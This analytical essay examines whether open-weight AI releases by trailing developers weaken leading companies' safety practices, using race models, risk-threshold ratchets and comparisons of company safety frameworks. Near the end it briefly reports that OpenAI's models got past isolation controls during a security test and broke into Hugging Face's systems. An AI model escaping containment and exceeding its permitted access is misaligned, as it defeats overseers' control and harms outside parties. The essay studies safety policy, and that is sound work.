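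The Decoder suggests that K3's uneven abilities may come from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Mowshowitz also thinks distillation from Claude explains part of K3's performance, though far from all of it. If they are right, a trailing developer might copy a leader's general skills without copying its most dangerous ones. That would depend on which outputs the developer had collected, so nobody could rely on it without checking.

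Even if an untested model turns out to be harmless, its developer may have been wrong to skip the test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that its model is a weak attacker and a 10% chance that it is a strong one. Releasing the model openly is worth 30 to the company and 40 to outsiders, in arbitrary units. The harm to outsiders is 20 if the model is weak and 600 if it is strong. A reliable test costs the company 5.

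| Choice | Total if weak | Total if strong | Expected total | Company's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without testing | +50 | −530 | −8 | +30 |
| Test, then release only if weak | +45 | −5 | +40 | +22 |

The test is well worth running even though it finds nothing nine times out of ten. But the company is better off skipping it, because the company pays for the test and loses the release if the result is bad, while the harm from a dangerous model falls on others. A developer that skipped the test would still usually release a harmless model. So K3's weak results don't show whether Moonshot tested enough, and strong results wouldn't have either.

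The reassurance from K3 is also temporary. According to Amazon, K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 63.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.2 and GPT-6 Astra 58.3. Command-line work isn't hacking, and K3.1 Pro is much further behind on other tests. Still, a developer that had skipped tests on K3 because it was behind would have had a weaker excuse for skipping them in November, when it openly released K3.1 Pro, which could match the leaders at some kinds of work.

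Of the three explanations, lower risk is the most plausible justification for the modest testing of K3 in computer security, but it doesn't apply to biology. Haste best explains the limited testing of R1. Neither explains K3's permissive safeguards. A skilled attacker could have removed any added refusals, but they would have made casual misuse harder with little downside, and a safety-minded developer would want a good reason to leave them out.

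### Documented misuse

Premise 2 can be true without a catastrophe. The clearest documented harm is still the child sexual abuse material that people make with modified image models, and it is enough to establish that outsiders bear some of the harm. It is harder to generalize from this case to attacks on infrastructure or with biological weapons. An abusive image is itself harmful, and making one takes little skill once somebody else has modified the model. An attacker who gets a laboratory protocol from a language model still has to obtain materials and carry out the protocol. Frequent misuse of image models therefore shows that many people are willing to abuse them, but not how many would attempt something much more difficult, or how many would succeed.

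For hacking, the gap between ability and damage is smaller, because the same model can plan an attack and carry it out. K3's completed run through the simulated network and Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3 both demonstrate ability, but documented misuse would also require a victim and some evidence of which model the attacker used. That evidence is often missing with open models.

The absence of a known disaster would also be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If open models made a major attack 10% likely in any given year, there would still be an 81% chance of seeing none in two years. If the annual risk were 1%, that chance would be about 98%. Two years without a major attack should therefore lower our estimate of the risk a little, but they aren't enough to establish which rate is correct. A safety-minded developer deciding whether to publish a model would have to put more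 weight on direct tests of what that model can do.

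## When competition lowers the safety of releases

According to Premise 4, when a trailing developer opens a model, its rivals loosen their own release policies. This requires one company's release to change what another gains by being careful. Several formal models describe how this could work, though in some of them competition makes companies wait too long instead.

### Competitive pressure as a slope

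The competitive pressure on a developer is how much a little more effort would raise its chance of winning if its rivals' efforts stayed the same. The pressure is zero in a lottery, where effort makes no difference. It is close to zero for a developer so far ahead or behind that extra effort would hardly change the result, and it is highest when developers are nearly equal.

Suppose two developers are competing to have the better model on a certain date, and either can gain about a week by skipping safety tests. Suppose also that luck matters, so a one-month lead gives only a 73% chance of winning. The table uses a logistic (S-shaped) curve to extend that assumption to other leads.

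| Position | Chance of winning with tests | Chance without tests | Gain from skipping them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months behind | 1.8% | 2.3% | 0.5 points |
| One month behind | 26.9% | 32.1% | 5.2 points |
| Level | 50.0% | 56.2% | 6.2 points |
| Four months ahead | 98.2% | 98.6% | 0.4 points |

A developer that is level with its rivals gains about twelve times as much from skipping the tests as one that is four months behind. The best open models trail the closed ones by roughly four months on general ability, so in the contest for the best model overall, a trailing developer should be under less pressure to skip tests than the leaders are. This counts against the worry that competition makes the companies that are behind rush the most.

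A trailing developer may be in a different contest, though, to have the best open model. Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon are all competing in that contest, where they are much closer to each other. The fall in Z.ai's shares around the Kimi K3 announcement suggests that investors think it matters. There may also be a smaller contest among people who publish adapted versions of open models on Hugging Face. *Racing to Release* (2026) suggests that they may feel growing pressure to release quickly while a popular base model is attracting attention.

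Developers under little competitive pressure can also be careless. A company with no chance of winning anything may still skip a test to save money. It would do so even without rivals, so reducing competition wouldn't make it run the test.

Competition can improve the kinds of safety that customers pay for, such as a model not deleting their files. But it threatens the kinds that don't help a company compete, such as resistance to malicious fine-tuning, which is a reason few customers have for choosing an open model.

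One experiment gives some reason to doubt that people relax when they are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

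The researchers had predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was higher, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Looking further, they found that players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so, and also when they were behind.

The finding about opponents is better supported than the one about race position. The effect of race position was statistically significant in one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113), and the estimates suggest that it disappears or reverses when the player has just chosen Unsafe. Being behind could also mean very little in this game. A player one step back could draw level in two rounds against an opponent who played Safe, which is more like being one month behind in the table than four. So the experiment doesn't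 contradict the slope view, but it suggests that one competitor's carelessness can make a rival careless too, which is close to what must be true for premise 4 to hold.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known formal model of careless AI development. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

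A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means capability matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the team expects to gain εse/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely for nothing. That costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

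s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore both reduce safety. Nobody outside the race has to suffer for this to happen, since a disaster hurts the teams too. Each team's effort to win lowers the others' chances, and together they take more risk than they would have agreed to.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas with μ set to 2.

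| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each knows its own | If each knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, as does a leader that knows a rival is close. Adding teams has a less consistent effect. If μ is 10, enmity is 1 and teams know only their own capability, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. The risk is lower with five because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

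The version in which everyone knows everyone's capability is closest to today's industry, where public rankings compare models soon after release. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the runner-up, and e the level of enmity. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to Δ/e, just low enough that overtaking isn't worth the risk for the runner-up. When e is 1, a lead of 0.6 means a 40% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance.

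In this model, a trailing developer can make the race more dangerous even if it never wins, because the leader takes more risk to stay ahead. This is one way premise 4 could hold, but only the second-place team has this effect. Anthropic's closest rivals in December 2026 were other closed developers, so by this logic a somewhat better open model wouldn't change how careful Anthropic was until it had passed OpenAI's and Google's models. It might matter sooner in a narrower market, such as ordinary programming, where the best open models already compete with closed ones.

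The model fits a race to a single decisive invention better than a series of product releases. In the model, the race has one winner and ends when somebody wins. Companies sell competing AI models side by side, and a company that loses one round can try again a few months later.

### Two firms deciding when to release

In *AI Safety and Competition*, a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study a market in which both firms can make money. Two equally good firms each have a new AI technology that may be unsafe, and each decides whether to release it in the first period or wait until the second. A firm makes a profit if its product is safe. If the product is unsafe, the firm pays for part of the harm and society bears the rest. After an early release, everybody learns whether the product is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. A firm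 that waits can run tests, which may miss a problem.

If one firm releases first and its product is safe, it keeps more than half of the market after the other firm enters. The paper defines a race to the bottom as both firms releasing early even though they would make more money in total if both waited.

For example, suppose each technology has a 55% chance of being unsafe, a firm's penalty for harm is as large as its profit from a safe product, and tests are perfect. Suppose also that the two technologies tend to share flaws, with a correlation of 0.5. A firm that releases early on its own then expects to lose 0.45 − 0.55, or 0.10 units, in the first period. Against that it can set the extra market share it would keep later, which matters only if both products turn out to be safe. The paper's formulas give these results:

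| Share the first firm keeps | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Less than about 65% | Both wait |
| About 65% to 81% | Both wait or both release early, depending on what each expects of the other |
| More than about 81% | Both release early |

In the middle case, neither firm would rush if it trusted the other to wait, so the paper attributes the rush to fear of missing out. Part of the reason is the paper's assumption that two firms releasing together split the market and therefore the penalty. That assumption is doubtful for open models, because a second dangerous set of weights may add to the harm, and both developers may face little penalty for it.

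Competition can also make the firms too slow. If tests are poor and the two technologies are likely to share the same flaws, each firm would like the other to release first so that it can learn from the result. Early releases are then rarer than is best for the two firms together. With equal penalties and profits, and both periods counting equally, the firms may race to the bottom when the chance of danger is lower and may wait too long as it rises. Once that chance exceeds about 73%, neither firm releases early, whether they compete or cooperate.

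This model resembles the AI industry more closely than a race with one winner does, but its firms are equally capable, so it has no trailing developer. The firms choose only when to release, not how much to spend on testing. The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product, which the developer of an open AI model can't do.

Removing that last assumption changes the value of an early release. For a single firm with the figures above, releasing early is worth 0.35 if the firm can withdraw an unsafe product, but −0.20 if it can't and has to pay for harm in both periods. A firm that pays for harm should therefore be more careful with open weights. If its penalty were only a tenth as large, however, an early release would be worth 0.79 even without the option to withdraw, so the firm would release immediately even without a rival. If the product were unsafe, outsiders would then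 suffer the harm in both periods.

In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) also assumes that both firms keep part of the market, with the larger share going to the first to release. A product becomes better and safer the longer its developer works on it. Qi concludes that both firms release too early, and earlier still when the first firm's share is larger.

The equations don't quite support that conclusion. If one firm releases at the early date Qi calculates, the other would earn more by waiting until its product was ready than by releasing at the same time and splitting the market. It is more likely that one firm would rush its release and the other would wait. That agrees with the slope view, because a firm that can no longer be first has no reason to hurry. Qi's assumption that better models are safer also fits open weights poorly, since a more capable model can do more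 damage once someone has removed its safeguards.

### When each developer decides alone

Developers can release too many dangerous models even when they aren't competing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any one member can take an action that affects everyone. Even if every member wants what is best for everyone, the action goes ahead whenever the most optimistic member thinks it is a good idea. A larger group is more likely to include someone who has badly misjudged the action.

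Suppose ten developers each have a model whose release would do more harm than good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the release safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. The chance that at least one releases is therefore about 65%. For N developers who each make the mistake with probability p, it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

This calculation assumes that the developers' mistakes are independent. Real developers use many of the same benchmarks and read the same government evaluations, so they will often be wrong together. If the ten developers belonged to two groups of five, and everyone within a group always agreed, the chance of a release would be 19%. If all ten always agreed, it would be 10%. But if they all relied on a test with the same blind spot, the 10% itself could be higher.

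The chance of a release also depends on how many developers would consider publishing. If only three of the ten would, because the others make their money by selling access, the chance falls to 27%. The number of such developers tends to grow over time as more of them reach any given level of capability, so caution by the first few may delay a release without preventing it.

Bostrom and colleagues say the problem is worse when nobody can undo the action, as with published weights. They suggest that members of such a group share their evidence, trust their own optimism less, or accept the group's decision. If the ten developers followed a majority vote, at least six would have to make the same mistake. If their errors were independent, that would happen only about once in 7,000 cases. Developers who can't hold a vote can require a higher estimated benefit before they release. In one of the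 paper's examples, a person deciding alone should act whenever the estimated benefit is above zero, but each of four people should act only if it is at least one standard deviation above zero.

A developer following this advice has to interpret its rivals' choices carefully. Anthropic and OpenAI would lose revenue by opening their best models, so their decision not to is weak evidence that opening such a model is dangerous. If Z.ai or Moonshot held back a model, that would be stronger evidence, because those companies usually release their models openly.

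The main objection is that people who act alone have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues themselves mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most of his colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that fear of punishment and group loyalty already discourage people from acting alone, so a general rule of deference would mostly slow progress. It recommends arguments about specific harms instead. Some commenters replied that the historical record is a less reliable guide to newer technologies, because more of their effects are global and hard to reverse.

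Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule should usually pass it on despite some doubts, because later trials exist to catch side effects. He thinks the curse matters most where society has no such protection against one person's optimism, as with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies, and he gives future AI as an example of all three. An open release lacks this protection because no later stage can stop a dangerous model from reaching the public.

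The unilateralist's curse is a separate problem from competition, but the two can combine. A company that expects to gain from a release has a motive to believe the release is safe. If this motive raised each developer's chance of wrongly judging a harmful release safe from 10% to 20%, the chance of at least one harmful release among ten developers would rise from 65% to 89%.

### Whether open models slow the race

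Open models may also reduce racing by making it less profitable to train new closed ones. Customers will pay no more for a closed model than the extra value it gives them over the best free alternative. If a closed model is worth $10 a day to a customer and the best open model is worth $6, the closed model's developer can charge up to $4. If somebody releases an open model worth $8, the developer can charge only $2. Companies therefore have less reason to enter the business.

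Suppose instead that an established company already has the $10 model and is considering training one worth $13. The new model would bring in an extra $3 per customer whether the open model is worth $6 or $8. If the open model is worth $11, the old model would earn nothing, and the new one would add only $2 per customer. In this calculation, a better open model either lowers the reward for building a stronger closed model or leaves it unchanged.

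The result changes if the company needs a minimum income to survive, say $3 per customer, and would rather not advance the frontier. While the open model is worth $6, the company earns $4 and can keep its current model. When the open model reaches $8, the company earns only $2 and has to train the better model, which would bring in $5. When the open model reaches $11, even the better model wouldn't earn enough, and the company gives up. Improvements in open models could therefore speed up a race at first and slow it down later.

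The calculation also assumes that only one company sells closed models. If several closed models are nearly equal, competition between them already keeps prices down, and an open model several months behind may make little difference. Other developers can also learn how to train strong models from open releases, which brings more of them into the race. A government that wants AI for national security may join once catching up looks feasible, even if doing so is unprofitable. Start-up founders tend to be confident and may keep spending long after expected profits have fallen.

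Lower profits could make a company test a model it has already trained more or less carefully, because they give it less reason to hurry but also less money for testing. Cheap open models also did not quickly remove the incentive to build closed ones, whose use kept growing after DeepSeek released R1.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that openness could make AI development either safer or less safe. He uses "openness" mainly to mean publishing source code and scientific ideas promptly, so his conclusions apply only partly to companies that publish weights but keep their training methods private. He argues that sharing code and ideas would narrow the gap between competitors. A leader that needed six months to make its AI safe might then lose its lead if it paused to do that work. It would also find it harder to adopt a precaution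 that made its AI slower or less capable.

However, openness may reduce the profit from inventing something and so discourage investment. It also lets outside researchers look for dangers that a company's own staff have missed. Bostrom thinks this is especially valuable because people can fool themselves more easily about an AI's safety than about its abilities. Developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race also have less reason to put speed ahead of safety.

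That last benefit depends on a commitment to stay open, and Bostrom points out that a company hasn't made one if it can close its later models. Trailing developers such as Moonshot can do this, so their rivals can't count on them to keep sharing after taking the lead.

Choi and colleagues suggest that public support for open weights could make early release less tempting, because a first mover keeps less of the market when customers have cheap alternatives. But in their model, a race to the bottom becomes more likely when competing technologies share the same flaws, and products built on one popular open model probably would share flaws.

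*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) provides the strongest result in favour of openness. It models three laboratories advancing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they are all under the same limit on the share of computing power they use for capabilities research, it takes 69 months and the chance is about 4%. These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's example and set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would choose to race at that speed.

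In this model, laboratories race because each wants to arrive first and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. The more laboratories there are, the harder each one races. If they all published their findings immediately, both reasons to race would disappear. No laboratory could get ahead, and each would have to consider all the danger it added, because its research would advance everyone's AI. They would slow to the pace of the common limit without needing an agreement about speed.

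Gan notes that real releases come late, leave some research private and help foreign rivals. Open-weight releases in 2026 were even further from the ideal, because most came from developers behind the frontier. These releases helped other trailing developers catch up, but the leaders kept their newest findings private and could still gain by arriving first.

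## How comparison with rivals can loosen release rules

Fear of losing a race gives a company a motive to release sooner. A company with a published safety framework also needs a justification, and it can find one by comparing itself with rivals. It may decide that because a similar model is already available, it can release one it would otherwise have held back. This is the most concrete way premise 4 could come true.

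### Marginal risk, absolute risk and thresholds

The marginal risk of a release is the risk with the release minus the risk without it. Absolute risk is the total risk after the release, including the risk from existing models and tools. If existing open models create a risk of 10, in arbitrary units, and a new one would raise it to 12, the marginal risk is 2 and the absolute risk is 12.

A safety threshold is the point at which a company's rules require action, such as adding safeguards or holding a model back. A company can set a threshold for either kind of risk, so it might refuse to release a model that adds more than 2, or one that takes the total above 14. In practice, most thresholds describe what a model can do, such as help a novice make a known pathogen. Even these usually involve a comparison, because "help" means more help than the novice could get elsewhere.

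There is a good case for looking at marginal risk. If attackers can already download a model that writes working exploits, withholding a second, equally good model barely hinders them, but it deprives everyone else of benefits such as lower prices or a supplier they trust. The safety-minded developer reasons this way too, since it compares the effects of opening its model with the effects of keeping it closed. OpenAI used the same reasoning when it compared gpt-oss with existing open models.

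How much risk a developer's open weights would add depends heavily on which models attackers can already use. The developer shouldn't count closed services that would ban the attacker. An open model that needs eight data-centre chips is hardly available to an attacker with a laptop, so a smaller model with the same abilities could add a lot of risk, even though other open models can already do the same things.

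### The ratchet

Suppose the best open model has a risk of 10, and every developer follows a rule that a release may add at most 2 to that risk. The table compares this rule with an absolute limit of 14.

| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Add at most 2 | Stay at or below 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 12 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Second | 12 | 14 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Third | 14 | 16 | Allowed | Not allowed |
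| Fourth | 16 | 18 | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Fifth | 18 | 20 | Allowed | Not allowed |

After five releases, the risk has doubled even though every developer has followed the rule. If the rule instead let each model be 20% more dangerous than the last, five releases would take the risk to about 25, but the absolute limit would stop the second release.

This can happen without any developer being careless, as long as each takes into account the models that others have already released. The releases must come one after another, though. If five developers published at the same moment, each comparing its model with the original 10, the most dangerous model would be at 12. A single developer could also go from 10 to 20 by comparing each new model with its own previous one.

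The example shows that the rule doesn't limit total risk, but a total of 20 may still be acceptable. If each release brought benefits worth 3 and harm worth 2, the public would be 5 better off after all five releases, and the limit of 14 would have reduced that gain by 3. If each brought benefits worth only 1, the public would be 5 worse off. The marginal rule allows both series because it doesn't account for benefits.

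A safety-minded developer would weigh the benefits of each release. It would also consider that its own release raises the baseline for the next developer, which is easy to overlook. Suppose its model would bring benefits of 2.3 and harm of 2, for a net gain of 0.3, but publishing it creates a 50% chance that a less careful rival releases a model with benefits of 1 and harm of 2. That adds an expected loss of 0.5, so the release is worth −0.2 overall. Nobody knows this probability for a real release, but a developer that uses its rivals' releases to justify its own has little reason to assume that they won't cite its release to justify theirs.

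### Whether the steps add up

The example's figures describe only the most dangerous model, so risk can accumulate this way even if attackers use only the best tool they can get. The example does assume that every step is the same size. If the first step were 2 and each later step were half the size of the one before, the risk would approach 14 but never pass it. Steps could shrink like this where an attacker's main obstacle is something other than AI capability, such as obtaining the materials for a weapon.

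The steps could also get larger. Suppose an attack has 32 stages, as in the network test of Kimi K3, and a model has to get each one right at the first attempt. A model that is 95% reliable at each stage would complete the attack 19% of the time. At 97% reliability the figure rises to 38%, and at 99% to 72%. A developer that compared scores on single stages would see only two improvements of two percentage points each. Real models can retry a failed stage, so the figures would differ, but small gains in reliability can still make a large difference in long tasks.

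Two models may also be more dangerous together than either is alone, for example if one finds flaws in software and the other writes convincing messages to employees. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* says the company may test for this by splitting a harmful task between models. A developer that compared its model only with the best rival would miss the combined danger.

### Defences and fixed baselines

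Defences may improve between releases. If defenders remove 1 unit of risk in each interval, the fifth release raises risk to 16 instead of 20, and the absolute limit first stops the fourth release instead of the third. If they remove 2 units each time, risk never rises above 12. Risk therefore ratchets up only when dangerous abilities spread faster than people can adapt to them.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. That is plausible for software, because a model that finds a flaw can often help repair it. But the repair has to reach users, and in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment the attacks were ready before that happened. Protection against a new pathogen would probably take much longer.

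Improving defences are at least as good a reason to wait as to release. Under an absolute limit, each repair to those defences lets a developer release a model it previously had to hold back. The marginal rule lets the developer publish at once, and waiting does not allow it to release anything more.

Another way to stop the ratchet is to compare each model with the tools that existed on a fixed date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does this for biology and chemistry. Its "High" threshold counts only the help a model gives a novice beyond a "baseline of tools available in 2021", which later releases by rivals can't change. In the example, letting models add a combined total of 4 to the original 10 is the same as setting an absolute limit of 14.

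A fixed baseline causes problems when a developer ignores it. Suppose one developer publishes an open model with a risk of 18. A careful developer whose model has a risk of 15 would still have to withhold it, even though attackers already have a more dangerous one. Withholding it would give up the benefits of release and prevent almost no harm. Competitor clauses are meant for this situation.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

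OpenAI's clause applies if another frontier developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that kind of capability. Critical is the higher of the two levels, at which a model could create a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

To lower its safeguards, OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the other developer has done. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must still keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim. OpenAI says this last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the revised framework focused on the clause.

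The last condition prevents one kind of ratchet. If safeguards were rated from 0 to 10, and OpenAI was at 8 when a rival released a comparable model at 4, OpenAI could go down to 5 but not to 3. A third company with the same clause would also have to stay above 4. Companies that follow the clause can't push each other below the least careful developer, though they can all end up just above it. If another developer then releases a model at 2, they can all lower their safeguards again.

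The condition about overall risk gives weaker protection. OpenAI doesn't say how large an increase in risk counts as meaningful, so several adjustments could each meet the condition and still add up to a large increase, as in the ratchet.

Open releases are especially likely to trigger such a clause. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so an open model with High capability would almost never have safeguards comparable to those of a closed service. A single trailing developer that published such a model could give OpenAI grounds to consider relaxing its own safeguards, even if that developer had tested the model carefully.

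Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without the competitor clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", among other things. This includes any rival models that have crossed the same threshold and what is publicly known about their safeguards. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but the clause's special conditions don't apply to this step. The company measures biological capability against the tools available in 2021, but it can consider what rivals have released since then when it judges its safeguards.

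### What other companies' rules allow

Meta's current framework, dated April 2026, has no explicit competitor clause, but it uses comparisons in several places. For each frontier model, Meta chooses a "reference class" of similar models, its own and other companies', to anticipate risks and decide which tests to run. It may revisit its safeguards "as frontier risks and industry practices evolve". When Meta measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, the comparison group can use existing AI models. The measured help will then shrink as those models improve, even if the new model would be just as useful to an attacker.

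Elsewhere Meta uses a baseline that rivals can't change. It includes a risk in the framework only if people couldn't cause the outcome using existing tools without general-purpose AI. Its cyberattack scenarios likewise compare cost and time with what would be possible "absent Frontier AI capabilities". The result may depend on which of these comparisons Meta's staff weigh most heavily.

The April 2026 revision made one comparison with rivals less important. Meta's main test used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a route to catastrophe. Under a strict reading, no model would do so once a rival's model could do the same thing, so a rival's release could have made Meta's model acceptable. The main test is now whether the model would "substantially contribute to" such a route, which can be true of many models at once. In April, Meta judged that its Muse Spark model probably posed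 a high chemical and biological risk before safeguards. It made this judgment even though an open model matched or beat Muse Spark on two of the three tests of practical obstacles in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*.

Meta also softened its response to models that fail the test. It changed "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" for models above the critical threshold, and "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" for those above the high threshold. More models may now count as dangerous, but Meta has more freedom to release them once it judges that its safeguards have reduced the risk.

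A framework's definition of which models it covers can also depend on rivals' models. Meta's earlier version covered models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Under that definition, a trailing developer could leave a powerful model outside its safety rules because a rival had a better one. As the leaders advanced, the developer could exempt increasingly powerful models. Meta's new definition also covers any model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. That threshold doesn't change with rivals' models, although Meta may replace it as industry practice changes.

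Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes a simpler rule, under which the company puts safeguards in place "before deploying any model that reaches these thresholds". This rule allows no exception based on what rivals have done. Rivals could still affect whether a model reaches a threshold, because Amazon's framework defines its weapons threshold by the help a model gives beyond other publicly available research or tools. If those tools include rivals' open models, each release makes the threshold harder to reach.

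Google DeepMind made its rules depend on other companies more openly. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that some protections do society much less good unless other developers adopt them too, and that its own adoption might depend on whether they did. This reasoning has merit, since a filter on one model achieves little if attackers can switch to another. But Google DeepMind didn't attach conditions like OpenAI's, so outsiders would find it harder to tell when the company had relaxed a protection for this reason.

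OpenAI and Meta both have stricter testing rules for open releases. OpenAI may need to reassess an existing model before publishing its weights, and its tests should include fine-tuning if the weights will be public. Meta says its standards apply to open, API and closed releases alike, but before an open release it also promises to train the model further in dangerous subjects to estimate the most an attacker could get from it. Amazon's report covers the closed Nova models, so it doesn't show how the company would treat an open one such as Ergo. Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep their best models closed, and their rules on weights are mainly about preventing theft.

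Even with stricter tests, a developer still has to choose a baseline. It can measure the worst case carefully and then judge it acceptable because another open model is nearly as dangerous.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It also had a competitor clause, under which Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and Anthropic would add only a little to the resulting risk. The company would then acknowledge the overall danger and make the case to the US government for regulation.

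In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would be less able to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that such promises made little sense when competitors were moving ahead quickly.

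Chris Painter of METR worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment at which people became alarmed. Comparison with rivals can loosen release rules in the same gradual way. In November the organisers of a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, cited the decision as evidence for their claim that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company".

Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a company whose pause would only change who was in the lead. It is weaker if rivals watch Anthropic when deciding how careful to be, because dropping its promise then makes it easier for them to drop theirs. Almost any company in a competitive industry could also make the same argument. If every developer waits for the others to stop, none will, even if they would all prefer a pause.

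This is the clearest case of a leading company loosening its rules and citing competition as a reason, but it only partly supports premise 4. Anthropic was referring to competitors in general, and the leading ones sell closed models. It didn't say that a trailing developer's open release had forced the change. The promise was also about pausing AI development, which is a different decision from how much to test a model before publishing its weights.

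No company is publicly known to have used a competitor clause. For OpenAI, the lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence that it hasn't formally done so, because its clause requires a public acknowledgement. The gpt-oss release wasn't a use of the clause, since OpenAI concluded that the model was below the High threshold, and the clause doesn't apply to models below it. For Google DeepMind, the lack of an announcement is weaker evidence.

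Anthropic didn't need its competitor clause, because it could rewrite the whole policy. Any company with a voluntary framework can do the same, so strict conditions on a competitor clause offer limited protection. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it is rewriting its framework too (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Its reasons were the hacking ability of its coming model, Astra, and a break-in by one of its unreleased models. The rewrite therefore isn't evidence that rivals are weakening OpenAI's rules. The new version will still be worth checking for a competitor clause and any conditions on it.

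### Restraint by the leaders

OpenAI and Anthropic have also slowed down while competing with each other. In July 2026, during an internal security test, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The following month, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

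OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites the model as an example of the company holding back when it needs more time, and says that the company's safety requirements slow down releases. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

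On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Anthropic said no security incident had prompted the decision, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). So, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, the company had chosen to wait. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, no doubt partly because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research.

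These cases count against a strong version of premise 4, in which competition always makes companies less careful. However, InfoCom reports that OpenAI said its pause hurt it competitively, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI has a reason to emphasise this harm, because it wants common standards so that more careful companies aren't at a disadvantage, but a pause in training at a leading company probably does set it back.

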